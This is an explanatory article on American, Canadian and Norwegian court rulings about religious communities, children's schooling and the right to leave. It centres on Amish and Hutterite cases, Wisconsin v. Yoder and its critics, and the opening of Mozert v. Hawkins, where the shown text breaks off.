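# Court Rulings on Religious Communities, Children's Schooling and the Right to Leave

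## The communities, the rights at stake and the legal tests

Courts in the United States, Canada and Norway have ruled on disputes between religious communities, their members and the state. These disputes concern who decides what a child of the community learns, and what members may take with them or have to give up when they leave. The two issues are linked because what people learn as children strongly affects whether they could live anywhere else as adults. The leading cases of the early 1970s involve the Old Order Amish and the Hutterites. Both groups descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who rejected infant baptism.

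### The Amish and the Hutterites

The Old Order Amish baptise people who are old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties, so Amish children have not yet joined the church or taken its vows. The political scientist James C. Foster, in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, traces the Amish separation from surrounding society to a literal reading of Paul's Epistle to the Romans, which tells Christians not to be "conformed to this world". Amish parents accept elementary school but see high school as a threat to their way of life. In Delaware in 1972, Amish children studied reading, writing and arithmetic and left school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. One of their teachers, Mrs. Joe Byler, had left school at the same point and said that a simple life required no more schooling.

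Hutterites live in farming settlements called colonies. *All Things in Common*, Jeff Longhofer's study of a 1989 trial in Manitoba, describes how they came to South Dakota in 1874 after nearly 250 years of communal life in Europe, and how anti-German harassment during the First World War drove most of them to Canada. Longhofer counted nearly 35,000 Hutterites on 356 colonies, a figure now decades old. Their central rule, which they take from the Book of Acts, is community of goods, meaning that members own nothing individually and the colony holds everything for the common benefit. People join by being baptised and vowing to submit to the church. Only baptised men vote on colony business, including the choice of officers and the expulsion of members.

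The Manitoba law professor Alvin Esau points out in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that Hutterites usually live and work on the colony all their lives, and that those who leave take nothing but their skills unless the colony makes them a gift. Longhofer reports that under Hutterite marriage vows, when the church tells a husband or wife to leave, the spouse and children are to remain. The Amish do not hold their property in common, so an Amish farmer who leaves still owns the farm. This difference helps explain why the best-known Amish case is about school and the Hutterite cases are about property.

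### Four interests

Judges in these disputes weigh the interests of the community, the parents, the child and the state. A community wants to survive by passing on its faith, choosing its own members and keeping its assets together. Parents want to direct their children's upbringing. They usually want what the community wants, though a parent who has left or faces expulsion may not. Children have an interest in learning enough to earn a living outside the community, in holding their own religious views, and in what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called an open future, which means reaching adulthood with the important choices still available. The state wants citizens who can support themselves and take part in public life, and also claims a duty to protect children from harm.

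Of these, the child's interest is the easiest to overlook, since children seldom go to court on their own behalf, and both their parents and the state claim to speak for them. *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, decided in 1972, let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. According to MTSU's entry, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the other justices had assumed that only the parents and the state had anything at stake. In disputes over expulsion, the person facing the community is normally an adult, who may lose a home and a livelihood.

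### Parents against the state: Meyer, Pierce and Prince

Three older American decisions weighed the power of parents against that of the state. A 1919 Nebraska law required all schools, including private ones, to teach in English and forbade them to teach modern foreign languages to pupils who had not passed the eighth grade. A Nebraska court convicted a teacher at a Lutheran parochial school for teaching a ten-year-old boy to read German from a collection of Bible stories. The state wanted English to be every child's mother tongue. It argued that some immigrant communities followed foreign leaders and lived in a foreign atmosphere, and that their children grew up to be less useful citizens.

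In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of liberty without due process of law, and Justice James McReynolds read "liberty" to include the right to "establish a home and bring up children". He granted that a state may go very far to improve its citizens, but not by measures that are arbitrary or have no reasonable relation to a purpose within its powers.

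Oregon's voters went further than Nebraska in 1922, adopting a law that required nearly all children between eight and sixteen to attend public schools. The law would have closed the private primary schools. A Catholic teaching order and a military academy sued, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for both. It held that the law unreasonably interfered with the liberty of parents and guardians to direct the upbringing and education of their children. "The child is not the mere creature of the State," McReynolds wrote. He also noted that nobody in the case had disputed the state's power to inspect private schools, require every child to attend some school, and insist on studies "plainly essential to good citizenship".

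Lawyers for religious parents have relied on *Meyer* and *Pierce* ever since, but the two decisions support them less than the famous sentence suggests. No parent was a party to either case. A teacher brought *Meyer*, and two corporations brought *Pierce*, where the immediate injury was the loss of business and property. The Catholic order's complaint did mention a child's right to influence the choice of school, but McReynolds did not address it in his ruling. The test also required only that a state act reasonably. Nebraska allowed foreign languages after the eighth grade, and Oregon exempted children who had completed it, while the Amish dispute is about schooling after that grade. Neither case involved parents who wanted no further schooling.

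In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court defined the limits of parental power more sharply. Massachusetts forbade girls under eighteen and boys under twelve to sell newspapers or periodicals in public places, and punished adults who helped them. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, took her nine-year-old niece Betty Simmons, who was in her custody, to preach and distribute religious literature with her. The Court upheld Prince's conviction under the child labour law, reasoning that a democratic society depends on the healthy growth of young people into mature citizens. Justice Wiley Rutledge acknowledged that parents have a right to give their children religious training. But the Court said the family "is not beyond regulation in the public interest", and the state may require school attendance and restrict child labour even against a claim of conscience. In MTSU's paraphrase,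 Rutledge reasoned that adults may make martyrs of themselves but have no similar right to make martyrs of their children.

After *Prince*, parents could choose a private school, but the state could require children to attend some school and forbid them to do work it considered harmful. The three cases did not settle what happens when a family's religion forbids schooling that the state requires of everyone.

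### The American tests

On that question, the parents must rely on the Free Exercise Clause, the part of the First Amendment that bars government from prohibiting the exercise of religion. A court first asks whether the law burdens religious exercise, meaning that it interferes seriously enough that the government has to justify it. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) and two later cases, the burden was financial: states had refused unemployment benefits to people who would not work under conditions that their religion forbade. If the court finds no burden, the claim fails before the court considers the child or the state's reasons for the law.

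Once a court finds a burden, it must decide how strong a justification to require from the government. *Sherbert* called for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American law, under which the government must show an interest of the highest order and means narrowly tailored to it. The government is considerably more likely to lose under this test than under the one in *Meyer* and *Pierce*. A legislature can nearly always point to a reasonable purpose for a school law, but it is much harder to show that it could not achieve that purpose while excusing a few families.

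The U.S. Supreme Court cut back the use of strict scrutiny in *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith* (1990). A private drug-rehabilitation organisation had dismissed Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote, a hallucinogen, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon made possession of peyote a felony, with no exception for worship, and refused the two men unemployment benefits. The Court sided with Oregon. Justice Antonin Scalia held that the Free Exercise Clause does not excuse a believer from a neutral and generally applicable law, meaning one that neither targets religion nor favours comparable secular conduct. A state could therefore ban a drug for everyone and enforce the ban against worshippers, though it could not ban an act of worship such as bowing before a golden calf.

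Scalia gave several reasons. He argued that a law that hampers religion only incidentally need not count as "prohibiting" it, just as a general tax does not prohibit the religion of people who think it sinful to support government. He cited an 1879 decision upholding the ban on polygamy, in which the Court had warned that religious exemptions would let every citizen "become a law unto himself", and a 1982 case in which an Amish employer had failed to win an exemption from Social Security taxes. He thought *Sherbert* suited unemployment benefits, where officials already look at each applicant's reasons, but not criminal bans, which involve no such inquiry. He added that courts could not keep exemptions within bounds by reserving them for practices central to a faith, because judges have no business deciding what is central. Scalia said that he was leaving *Sherbert* standing, but the textbook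 chapter *The Return to Neutrality* observes that his opinion in effect replaced strict scrutiny with a requirement of neutrality.

*Yoder* was difficult to reconcile with this rule, because Wisconsin's attendance law applied to every family and the Amish had still won. Scalia answered that *Yoder* had combined the Free Exercise Clause with a separate constitutional right, the right of parents under *Pierce* to direct their children's education. He noted that Smith and Black's case was not a "hybrid situation", since it involved no such second right. As the Pew Research Center explains his argument, the Court would have rejected the earlier claims as well without that combination.

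This reservation matters greatly for religious parents, but it is hard to apply. If the parental right is strong enough to win by itself, the religious claim adds nothing. If neither claim could win by itself, it is not obvious why the two together should. One can read the reservation as a real principle about families who pass on a faith, or as a way to avoid overruling *Yoder*. Scalia's opinion gives some support to the first reading, since he stressed that Oregon's drug law was not an attempt to regulate how people raise their children in their beliefs.

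Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 to counter *Smith*. According to an editor's note in Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith*, the Act requires a government that burdens religion to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of furthering it. In 1997 the Court held that Congress could not impose this test on the states, which write most school law. Several conservative justices have suggested that the Court decided *Smith* wrongly, according to the National Constitution Center.

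### The Canadian starting point

Canadian judges approach disputes inside a religious community through private law. They treat a church as a voluntary association, a private group that people join by choice, and ask what the members agreed to and on what terms the property is held. Individuals rarely own church property. Trustees or a non-profit corporation hold it for certain purposes or for the current members, and a court reads the trust to find out who may benefit. Esau explains that people who fall outside the trust's terms are free to leave but can claim nothing, however much money and labour they have contributed. In an 1867 Ontario case, a judge suggested that a congregation that changed denominations could not keep its land against even one member who stayed faithful to the original trust, although the land's donor had joined the majority in changing. Taking this approach, the Supreme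 Court of Canada held in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that expelled Hutterites had no right to a share of their colony's assets.

Esau is uneasy about giving one side all the common assets, at least when a whole church splits. He asks why courts could not presume that each side takes an equal or proportionate share unless the documents provide otherwise. He concedes that a judge would then have to tell a genuine split from an ordinary expulsion or a change of religion, which is not easy.

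A member who challenges the expulsion itself must base the claim on a legal right. The Highwood Congregation, a group of about a hundred Jehovah's Witnesses in Calgary, expelled Randy Wall in 2014 because its elders thought him insufficiently repentant for sins he had admitted. Wall, a realtor, told the courts that his Witness clients then declined to deal with him. He argued that the elders had denied him natural justice, which at common law requires at least notice, a chance to answer and an unbiased decision-maker. In *Highwood Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Judicial Committee) v. Wall* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously refused to hear the complaint. Justice Rowe accepted that the expulsion had affected Wall, but Wall had no contract with the congregation and no property right in his customers. A court can review the fairness of an expulsion only when such a right is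 at stake, and it may then consider whether the association followed its own rules, observed natural justice and acted in good faith, but not whether the member deserved to be expelled.

Written rules do not necessarily amount to a contract. Five people expelled from an Ethiopian Orthodox congregation in Ontario relied on its constitution and bylaws to challenge their expulsion, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in *Ethiopian Orthodox Tewahedo Church of Canada St. Mary Cathedral v. Aga* (2021). Members of a church or a bridge club may accept rules without intending a court to enforce them. The test is whether a reasonable observer would conclude that the parties intended to bind themselves legally. Justice Rowe thought this more likely where a home or a job is at stake, and cited the Hutterite cases, in which the colony's agreement with its members covered their rights to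 live there and to receive its support. *Extending the Wall* (2021), a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, objects that *Aga* leaves even clear written rules without any judicial scrutiny in many parts of Canada.

Under the Canadian rule, a member's access to a court hearing therefore depends on the kind of loss. A Hutterite who stands to lose a house can get a hearing on whether the procedure was fair. A Jehovah's Witness cannot get one solely because his friends stop speaking to him and his customers leave, even if the loss hurts just as much.

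The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, protects freedom of religion, but section 32 applies it only to legislatures and governments. When a member sues another member or the colony, neither side can rely on the Charter directly, although the Supreme Court of Canada accepts that it may influence how judges develop the common law. The Charter does apply to provincial school laws, because they are acts of government.

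American courts, by contrast, regard a court order in a private dispute as an act of the state, so the First Amendment limits what judges may decide about a church. Courts in the two countries responded differently when the same schism divided Hutterite colonies on both sides of the border in the 1990s. Manitoba's courts took up the colonies' disputes and, in Esau's view, came close to having to rule on which faction was entitled to the property. In South Dakota, a federal court in 1994 and the state supreme court in 1999 refused to decide who owned the land, because doing so would have required them to decide which faction was truly Hutterite.

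## Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972): Amish children and the last years of school

In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court took up the question that *Prince* had left open, in a case about three Amish fathers in southern Wisconsin who would not send their children to high school. The fathers won, largely because their lawyer had presented extensive evidence about the Amish at trial and the state had presented almost none. The justices disagreed about whether anyone should have asked the children for their views.

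### The dispute in New Glarus

Amish families began to settle around New Glarus, a small town south of Madison, in the mid-1960s. Some had left Iowa to get away from truancy officials, according to Berry's (2005) review of Shawn Francis Peters's book on the case. The quarrel with the New Glarus schools began over gym class. Jonas Yoder, a hog farmer who had moved from Ohio, objected to his daughters having to change into gym uniforms and shower at school, according to *Supreme Court Lecture Recalls Amish School Case* (Walsh, 2011), a report on a lecture by Peters.

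By August 1968 the Amish had opened their own primary schools, which stopped at the eighth grade. State aid depended on a September count of pupils, so the district stood to lose about $20,000. The superintendent asked the parents to send their children back until the count was over. They refused, and he pressed county officials to prosecute. Peters leaves open whether the refusal was the superintendent's motive.

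Amish leaders and their supporters had also failed to persuade the Wisconsin legislature to exempt children who had finished the eighth grade. On October 23, 1968, the state charged three fathers with breaking the compulsory attendance law, which required children to attend a public or private school until they turned sixteen. Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. All three had finished the eighth grade, and their parents had not enrolled them in any school since.

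The fathers were reluctant to defend themselves because their church opposed "going to law". William Lindholm, a Lutheran pastor from Michigan who had founded the National Committee for Amish Religious Freedom, offered to provide a lawyer and pay for one. According to Berry, church leaders came to accept a distinction between starting a lawsuit and answering one. Lindholm helped by pointing out that the apostle Paul had defended himself in court and appealed to Rome.

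### The trial record

The committee hired William Ball, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had argued religion cases before the U.S. Supreme Court. Ball expected to lose at first and set out to build a record for the higher courts. *U.S. Supreme Court Case*, which Lindholm wrote for the committee while the justices were considering the appeal, lists the witnesses. John Hostetler, an anthropologist at Temple University, testified that if the Amish had to take in the values of an ordinary high school, "their religion will be destroyed". He had spent three years studying Amish schooling for the U.S. Office of Education and found that Amish pupils scored slightly above the norm on a standard test of basic skills. Donald Erickson, an education professor at the University of Chicago, told the court that the Amish learned by doing and did a better job than most people, judging by their low rates of unemployment,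 delinquency and divorce. A local law officer said the Amish youths were not involved in crime, and the county's welfare director said that no Amish person had ever been on public assistance.

The prosecution showed that the children were not attending New Glarus High School and called no witnesses on any other issue. Nobody contradicted Ball's experts at trial or later.

Their evidence was good on some points and missing on others. The test scores measured only how well the first eight years of school had worked, not the ninth and tenth grades. The figures on crime, welfare and work covered people who had grown up Amish and stayed, and nobody had followed those who left. Lindholm reported that leavers had no difficulty finding a place in the larger society and that two former Amishmen on his committee held doctorates, but two men are a small sample.

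The Green County Court convicted the fathers and fined each of them $5. It accepted that the law interfered with their sincere beliefs but found attendance until sixteen a "reasonable and constitutional" requirement (quoted by MTSU). A circuit court agreed. In January 1971 the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed, holding that the state had not shown an interest strong enough to override the fathers' religious freedom. Chief Justice Harold Hallows thought it wrong to force a worldly education on all Amish children "to confer a dubious benefit on the few" who might later reject their religion.

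The state's attorney general appealed, fearing that other groups would now challenge school regulations. He had some reason for confidence because Kansas courts had recently upheld the conviction of an Amish church member, LeRoy Garber, under a similar law. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the case in December 1971 and decided it on May 15, 1972.

### Chief Justice Burger's reasoning

Seven justices took part because two of the Court's nine members had only just been replaced. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of the seven. His opinion, reprinted at length in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, starts from the strict test in *Sherbert*. He wrote that running public schools is among the most important things a state does, but that "only those interests of the highest order and those not otherwise served" can outweigh a legitimate claim to the free exercise of religion.

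Burger next asked whether the Amish were making a religious claim. The Free Exercise Clause does not protect a way of life that rests on secular reasons, however admirable. His example was Henry David Thoreau, who rejected the values of his day and lived alone at Walden Pond. Thoreau's choice was "philosophical and personal", so he would have had to obey the school law. The Amish farmed and lived apart because they believed that the Bible commanded it, and their church's rules governed daily conduct in great detail. Wisconsin had conceded that the fathers were sincere, and it did not dispute that Amish belief and the Amish way of life were inseparable. Under this reasoning, a secular commune with the same farms, apprenticeships and clean record would have lost.

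Burger described the burden on religious exercise in two ways. The law compelled the fathers, under threat of criminal punishment, to do what their religion plainly forbade. It also put Amish teenagers in high schools that worked against their upbringing by rewarding competition, intellectual distinction and worldly success, and by taking them away from the community at the age when they were supposed to learn its work and prepare for baptism. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) objects both to "exposing Amish children to worldly influences" and to interfering with their religious development at a crucial stage. Read narrowly, the case stops a state from forcing people to do what their faith prohibits. A broader reading, which the Court took up in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), also covers schooling that undermines what parents teach.

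The expert evidence persuaded Burger that the danger was real and not just felt by the fathers. He wrote that if Wisconsin enforced the law, the Amish would have to give up their beliefs and assimilate, or move to "some other and more tolerant region". Yutzy was already living in Missouri by the time of the argument.

Wisconsin argued that the First Amendment protected religious belief but not action, and that the attendance law applied to everyone alike. Burger rejected both arguments. He thought that belief and action could not be "neatly confined in logic-tight compartments" in this setting, and he held that a law neutral on its face may still burden religion unduly. The Court later abandoned the second point as a general rule in *Smith*.

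Wisconsin gave two reasons for requiring school until sixteen: education prepares citizens to take part in democratic government, and it makes people self-reliant. Burger accepted both, but he thought the last year or two of compulsory school would add very little, for Amish children, to eight years of ordinary schooling and a farm apprenticeship.

On self-reliance, Burger pointed out that the Amish supported themselves and refused public welfare, and that Congress had recognised this by exempting such groups from Social Security. Amish boys learned farming and Amish girls learned to run a household by working beside adults, which he thought suited them better than a classroom would. On citizenship, he noted that the Amish had run orderly, law-abiding communities in America for more than two hundred years without high school. He compared them to the "sturdy yeoman" who was Thomas Jefferson's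 ideal of a democratic citizen.

Wisconsin replied that some Amish children would leave the community and be badly prepared for life outside it. Burger called this "highly speculative". The state had offered no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members or that people who left became a burden on anyone. He supposed that employers would want those who left because they would be reliable and used to hard work.

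The state also relied on *Prince*, where the Court had put the welfare of a nine-year-old girl above her guardian's religious wishes. The state claimed a power, as guardian of all children, to give them secondary education regardless of their parents' wishes. Burger answered that one or two fewer years of school would not harm an Amish child's health or leave the child unable to earn a living or carry out a citizen's duties. He also thought this power had no obvious limit.

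### The weak points in the majority's case

Neither side knew how former Amish people fared, so the outcome depended as much on strict scrutiny as on the facts. Under the milder test in *Meyer* and *Pierce*, a state could probably have relied on the common-sense view that more schooling helps people who change their way of life. *Sherbert* required the state to prove this, and Wisconsin had not tried. Peters believes that Ball simply did a better job than Wisconsin's lawyers, and Berry agrees that the outcome might have been different if the state had presented a case about people who leave.

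Peters also doubts that the law threatened the Amish faith at all. He considers the lawsuit unnecessary because Wisconsin let religious groups run their own schools, so the Amish could have opened a high school without gym uniforms or worldly classmates. The trial evidence partly counters this argument. The fathers objected to high school "public or private" because long days at a desk kept teenagers away from the farm work and religious training they were meant to be doing. An Amish high school would have kept them away from worldly classmates but still taken up that time. However, no witness seems to have explained why a school run by the church could not have combined lessons with farm work and religious training.

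Burger held that one or two years of high school would make almost no difference to a child's prospects, but also that they might destroy the Amish community. If high school would draw many young people out of the church, they must find something at school that changes what they want, and missing it is not trivial. Burger's answer was that the harm came from the timing. A fourteen-year-old who spends the week at high school misses the apprenticeship and makes friends outside the community, whether or not the lessons are any use. This makes the two claims consistent, but it does not make those years unimportant to a child who would have preferred the friends and the lessons.

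### A showing that few other groups could make

Near the end of his opinion, Burger tried to keep the exemption narrow. He wrote that the Amish had made a convincing showing, "one that probably few other religious groups or sects could make". As Canopy Forum's *Yoder's Rumspringa* (2026) explains, this included the sincerity of their beliefs, the close connection between those beliefs and their way of life, and the adequacy of their own vocational training, which Burger thought the hardest to prove. A group also needed a history of consistent practice, and the Amish had almost three hundred years of it. Burger contrasted them with people claiming to have "recently discovered" a more enlightened way to raise children.

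Chief Justice Burger justified the limit on practical grounds, saying that courts are not school boards and are badly placed to judge which parts of a curriculum are necessary, so they should seldom grant exemptions. Wisconsin had warned that many other groups would seek exemptions if the Amish won one. Lindholm replied that several states had exempted the Amish for up to fifteen years and no other groups had followed.

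However, the limit disadvantages new religious movements, which cannot have a three-hundred-year record, however sincere their members are. A poorer or more troubled community than the Amish would also struggle to prove that its home training was adequate, even if its faith forbade high school just as firmly. And a judge who applies Burger's standard has to decide how closely a practice is tied to a religion and whether the religion's way of life is a success. Scalia argued in *Smith* that judges have no business deciding what is central to a faith, which Burger had done in *Yoder*. On the other hand, the standard required more than a bare right of parents would, and the Amish won partly because they could show that their children learned to make a living.

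### How the opinions treated the children

The three children whose schooling was in question were not parties to the case. Wisconsin had prosecuted their fathers, and Burger used this to put the children's rights aside. He reasoned that the Court was deciding whether the state could punish the parents, and that nobody had shown the parents were keeping their children out of school against the children's wishes. Buss (1999), in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?*, gives the majority some credit. She writes that when a court weighs the parents' claim against the state's, it is really comparing two views of what is good for the child. The court therefore considers the child's welfare, though not the child's own opinion.

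Justice Byron White, joined by Justices William Brennan and Potter Stewart, agreed with the result but found the case much closer. As Morgan (1986) summarises in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, White pointed out that many Amish children left the community as adults and had to make their way in the larger world. He thought the state had a legitimate interest in developing the abilities of all its children and encouraging "a spirit of free inquiry". He sided with the fathers because their children had already had eight years of school, and he could not say that the need for only two more outweighed the importance of leaving school at that point to the survival of the Amish. He added that it would be "a different case" if the religion forbade all schooling.

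Burger treated people leaving the community as a possibility that the state had failed to prove, while White assumed that some would leave and that the state could plan for them. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, reads *Yoder* as recognising a right to leave one's religion, a reading that fits White's opinion better than Burger's. Neither justice said what a person needs to be able to leave, a question later raised directly in court in *Lowen v. Quebec* (2020).

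Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He accepted that high school was contrary to the Amish religion, but he denied that the parents alone could decide the matter. He argued that exempting the parents would inevitably impose their idea of religious duty on their children, and that a court should not allow this without asking any child old enough to have a view. Three years earlier the Court had ruled that pupils as young as thirteen had a constitutional right to wear armbands to school in protest. Douglas saw no reason why children of that age should have less of a say about their own education. "It is the future of the student, not the future of the parents" that was in danger, he wrote. A child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and would have to break with the Amish tradition to do so.

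Frieda Yoder, the only one of the three children to testify, said that high school was against her religious belief, so Douglas joined the other justices in her father's case. The Court therefore ruled unanimously for Jonas Yoder and six to one for Miller and Yutzy. Stewart, joined by Brennan, replied briefly to Douglas that nothing in the record suggested that the children's beliefs differed from their parents'.

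This was true, but the record could hardly have suggested anything else. Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy never testified. Lindholm wrote that the "young people" had told the court they did not want to go to high school, although only Frieda had. Buss reprints her testimony, which is very short. Ball asked whether she believed in the Amish religion, whether she wanted to live in the Amish way and whether high school would be against her belief, and she said yes each time. The state's lawyer asked whether religion was the only reason she was not in school, and she said yes again. The one answer he seems not to have expected was that she had failed a grade, and he did not ask about it.

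Frieda gave these answers in open court, in front of her family's minister, who had already testified that her religion required her to stay out of high school. Buss argues that nobody could know whether she was telling the truth, since a girl who believed her answers and a girl who wanted to go to high school would both have had good reason to say the same thing. If Buss is right, Douglas was wrong to treat Frieda's testimony as settling her father's case, and Stewart could infer nothing from the silence of the other two children.

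### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) gave critics of the ruling their best-known argument, although Feinberg did not think the ruling mistaken. He argued that adults must protect some rights, which he called rights-in-trust, until children are able to use them. Choosing a religion is one such right. Other people can violate a right-in-trust years before the child could use it. For example, anyone who cuts off the legs of an infant who cannot yet walk violates the infant's right to walk later. Education can do something similar. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's warning that schooling which fits a child for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options". Such a child could become a pious Amish farmer but would find it hard to become an engineer, a doctor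 or a lawyer.

This sounds like an argument for Douglas, but Feinberg sided with White because he thought the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child and possibly crucial for the survival of the Amish. Bandman finds this inconsistent. He argues that a pupil who stops after the eighth grade is unlikely to start the eleventh, and so also loses everything the two missed years lead to. He offers no figures, and the question can't be settled without them. Wisconsin's law released everyone at sixteen, so a victory for the state would have given Barbara and Frieda less than a year of high school and no diploma. But a sixteen-year-old who is already in high school can carry on, while one who left at fourteen has to start again, usually with a job and perhaps soon with a family. Bandman is right to judge the two years by the schooling they lead to, rather than by what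 pupils learn in them, as Feinberg did.

Some philosophers doubt that keeping a child's options open is the right aim. Every upbringing closes off some options, and Amish life offers some that are hard to find elsewhere. Someone who grows up in a suburb can become a lawyer but will find it very hard to become Amish at thirty, with the language of faith, farm skills and family ties that go with it. A state that prefers the upbringing that leads to the most careers is therefore judging what a good life is, and it needs to defend that judgment. Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that children have no distinctive right of this kind. He argues that whatever is sound in the idea follows from the child's interests or from other, undisputed rights.

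This objection works against the strong version of Feinberg's principle, which requires parents and schools to maximise a child's options. It is less effective against a weaker version, which requires only that a person be able to earn a living outside the community at eighteen. One can accept that every upbringing rules out some options and still think that someone who cannot do this has a complaint. The dispute then returns to whether eight years of school and a farm apprenticeship are enough, which the trial left unanswered.

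The philosopher Richard Arneson and the political scientist Ian Shapiro attacked the ruling more directly in "Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom" (1996). They argue that parents hold their authority in trust for the child, and that a person's religious freedom does not include deciding how someone else will live, even their own child. On this view, the fathers' claim should have counted for much less than Burger allowed. Arneson and Shapiro also hold that children are owed an education that prepares them to take part in a democracy and to think critically about how they want to live. By that standard, Burger expected too little of citizens when he asked only whether the Amish obeyed the law and supported themselves, because citizens may also vote on taxes, schools and wars that affect other people.

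Shelley Burtt's reply, "In Defense of *Yoder*" (1996), appeared in the same volume. Like the critics, Burtt starts from what children need, rather than from any right of parents to make their children resemble them. But she includes moral and spiritual needs, and she thinks parents who are seriously trying to meet those needs deserve deference when their faith conflicts with what the school requires. A child raised in a demanding tradition may become better able to judge how to live than one who has sampled many traditions and absorbed none. On this view, the state must show that the parents are neglecting something the child needs, not just that officials would have chosen a fuller education.

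Both sides treat parental authority as something that exists for the child's sake, but they differ over who should get the benefit of the doubt. Arneson and Shapiro distrust the parents because they have a stake in the outcome, since high school might lead their son or daughter to leave the faith. Burtt's defenders can answer that the state has a stake too. *Social Reproduction and Religious Reproduction* describes the case as a clash between a society that uses schools to perpetuate its way of life and parents who want to pass on their religion. Neither is a neutral guardian, but the parents' interest is more immediate, and a fourteen-year-old who depends on them for everything is poorly placed to resist it. Burtt's argument is most convincing for the eight years of schooling that the Amish accepted and the religious training that went with it. It is less convincing for the decision to end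 school at fourteen, because that decision affects what the child can do after the parents' authority has ended.

Defenders of the Amish can also point to *rumspringa*, or "running around", a custom that Buss mentions. Many Old Order communities allow older teenagers a period to try out the outside world before they decide about baptism, which makes their choice better informed. But *rumspringa* comes after they have left school, so it can show them what life is like elsewhere without giving them the qualifications for most of it.

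### If one of the children had wanted high school

Burger left open what should have happened if Barbara Miller had told the county court that she wanted to go to high school. He hinted at his own view, though, warning that a state would raise "grave questions of religious freedom" if it followed a child's wishes on religion and schooling against those of the parents.

Part of Burger's argument would nevertheless have failed. He had written that high school conflicted with the Amish faith "both as to the parent and the child", and for Barbara the second half would have been false. Requiring her to attend would not have burdened her religion, but letting her father keep her at home might have. Some justices might also have changed their votes. Douglas thought that the state might well be able to override the parents of a mature child who wanted to attend. Stewart and Brennan had relied on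 the absence of any disagreement within the families, and White had found the case close even without one. If those three had joined Douglas, Miller would have lost by four votes to three, while Yoder still won. This is a guess, since the justices never had to decide the question, but it shows how much of the majority depended on the children not having objected.

Winning would not have solved Barbara's problem, because the law her father had broken provided for a fine. Buss asks what the state would have done if a family still refused, and whether it would have called out the National Guard to escort the girl to class. Even a gentler method would have set her against her parents every school day. If the court had asked for her opinion and then overruled it, she would have taken the risk for nothing. Buss concludes that Douglas identified a real gap in the law but proposed a solution that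 was worse than the problem.

Buss would let children have religious rights of their own but leave it to them to come forward. Courts would stop questioning children like Frieda. A child who came forward would get a free lawyer and could join her parents' case or bring her own. If she won, the state might have to let her register for school herself. The model is *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that a pregnant girl must be able to ask a judge, instead of her parents, to approve an abortion. Buss admits that some children with good claims won't take the initiative. She accepts this for religion because a teenager can hold a belief privately and act on it as an adult, whereas a pregnant girl can't put off her decision until adulthood.

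School fits this distinction awkwardly. Barbara could have kept her doubts about the Amish faith to herself until she was eighteen, but she could not have put off ninth grade until then. In that respect her claim was more like the pregnant girl's than the believer's, and a system that waits for the child to speak would often have acted too late. The hearing Douglas wanted would at least have come in time. A judge could try to meet Buss's objection to it by talking to the child in private, as judges in custody cases often do, but a father who then lost his exemption would easily have worked out that the child's answers were the reason.

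An Amish fifteen-year-old would also have had to hire a lawyer and take her own parents to court, and the church disliked litigation most of all. She could have expected a much worse reaction than the fathers, who had only answered a prosecution. Even that divided New Glarus. Conservative members thought the fathers should have offered no defence, and the argument was one of several reasons the community broke up. Within a few years of the victory, most of its roughly two hundred members had moved away, including the Yoders. Jonas Yoder said of the attention, "For me, I wish it had been someone else."

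## Mozert v. Hawkins (1987): objecting to a school reading series

Eleven years after the Amish fathers won *Yoder*, seven families in Hawkins County, in eastern Tennessee, asked that their children be allowed to stay in public school but skip one set of reading books. This was a much smaller request than that of the Amish fathers, who wanted their children out of high school altogether. A trial judge granted the families' request in 1986, but a federal appeals court reversed his decision the next year, holding that a school book does not burden a child's religion merely by exposing the child to unwelcome ideas.

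### How the dispute began

In May 1983 the county school board adopted a reading series from the publisher Holt, Rinehart and Winston for grades 1 to 8. Teachers in grades 1 to 4 used the books throughout the day, alongside other subjects, while grades 5 to 8 had a separate reading period. The schools wanted pupils to learn "critical reading", which meant recognising the words and also comparing and evaluating the ideas in a story.

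That autumn Vicki Frost, who had three children in the county's schools, found a story about a visit to Mars that involved mental telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. Frost, who called herself a born-again Christian, objected on religious grounds to any teaching about telepathy, so she read on and found more that troubled her. In *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out*, the law professor Nomi Stolzenberg (1993) mentions excerpts from *The Wizard of Oz*, the witches' chant from *Macbeth* and pictures of women in nontraditional roles. Frost also objected to a passage in which Anne Frank urges her friend Peter to find "some religion" without saying which.

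Frost and other parents formed a group that petitioned the board to remove the series. They also asked individual schools to excuse their children, and the principal of Church Hill Middle School agreed. Seven children there and two at elementary schools worked from other readers, usually in another room, while their classmates used the Holt books. The principal of a third elementary school refused two families.

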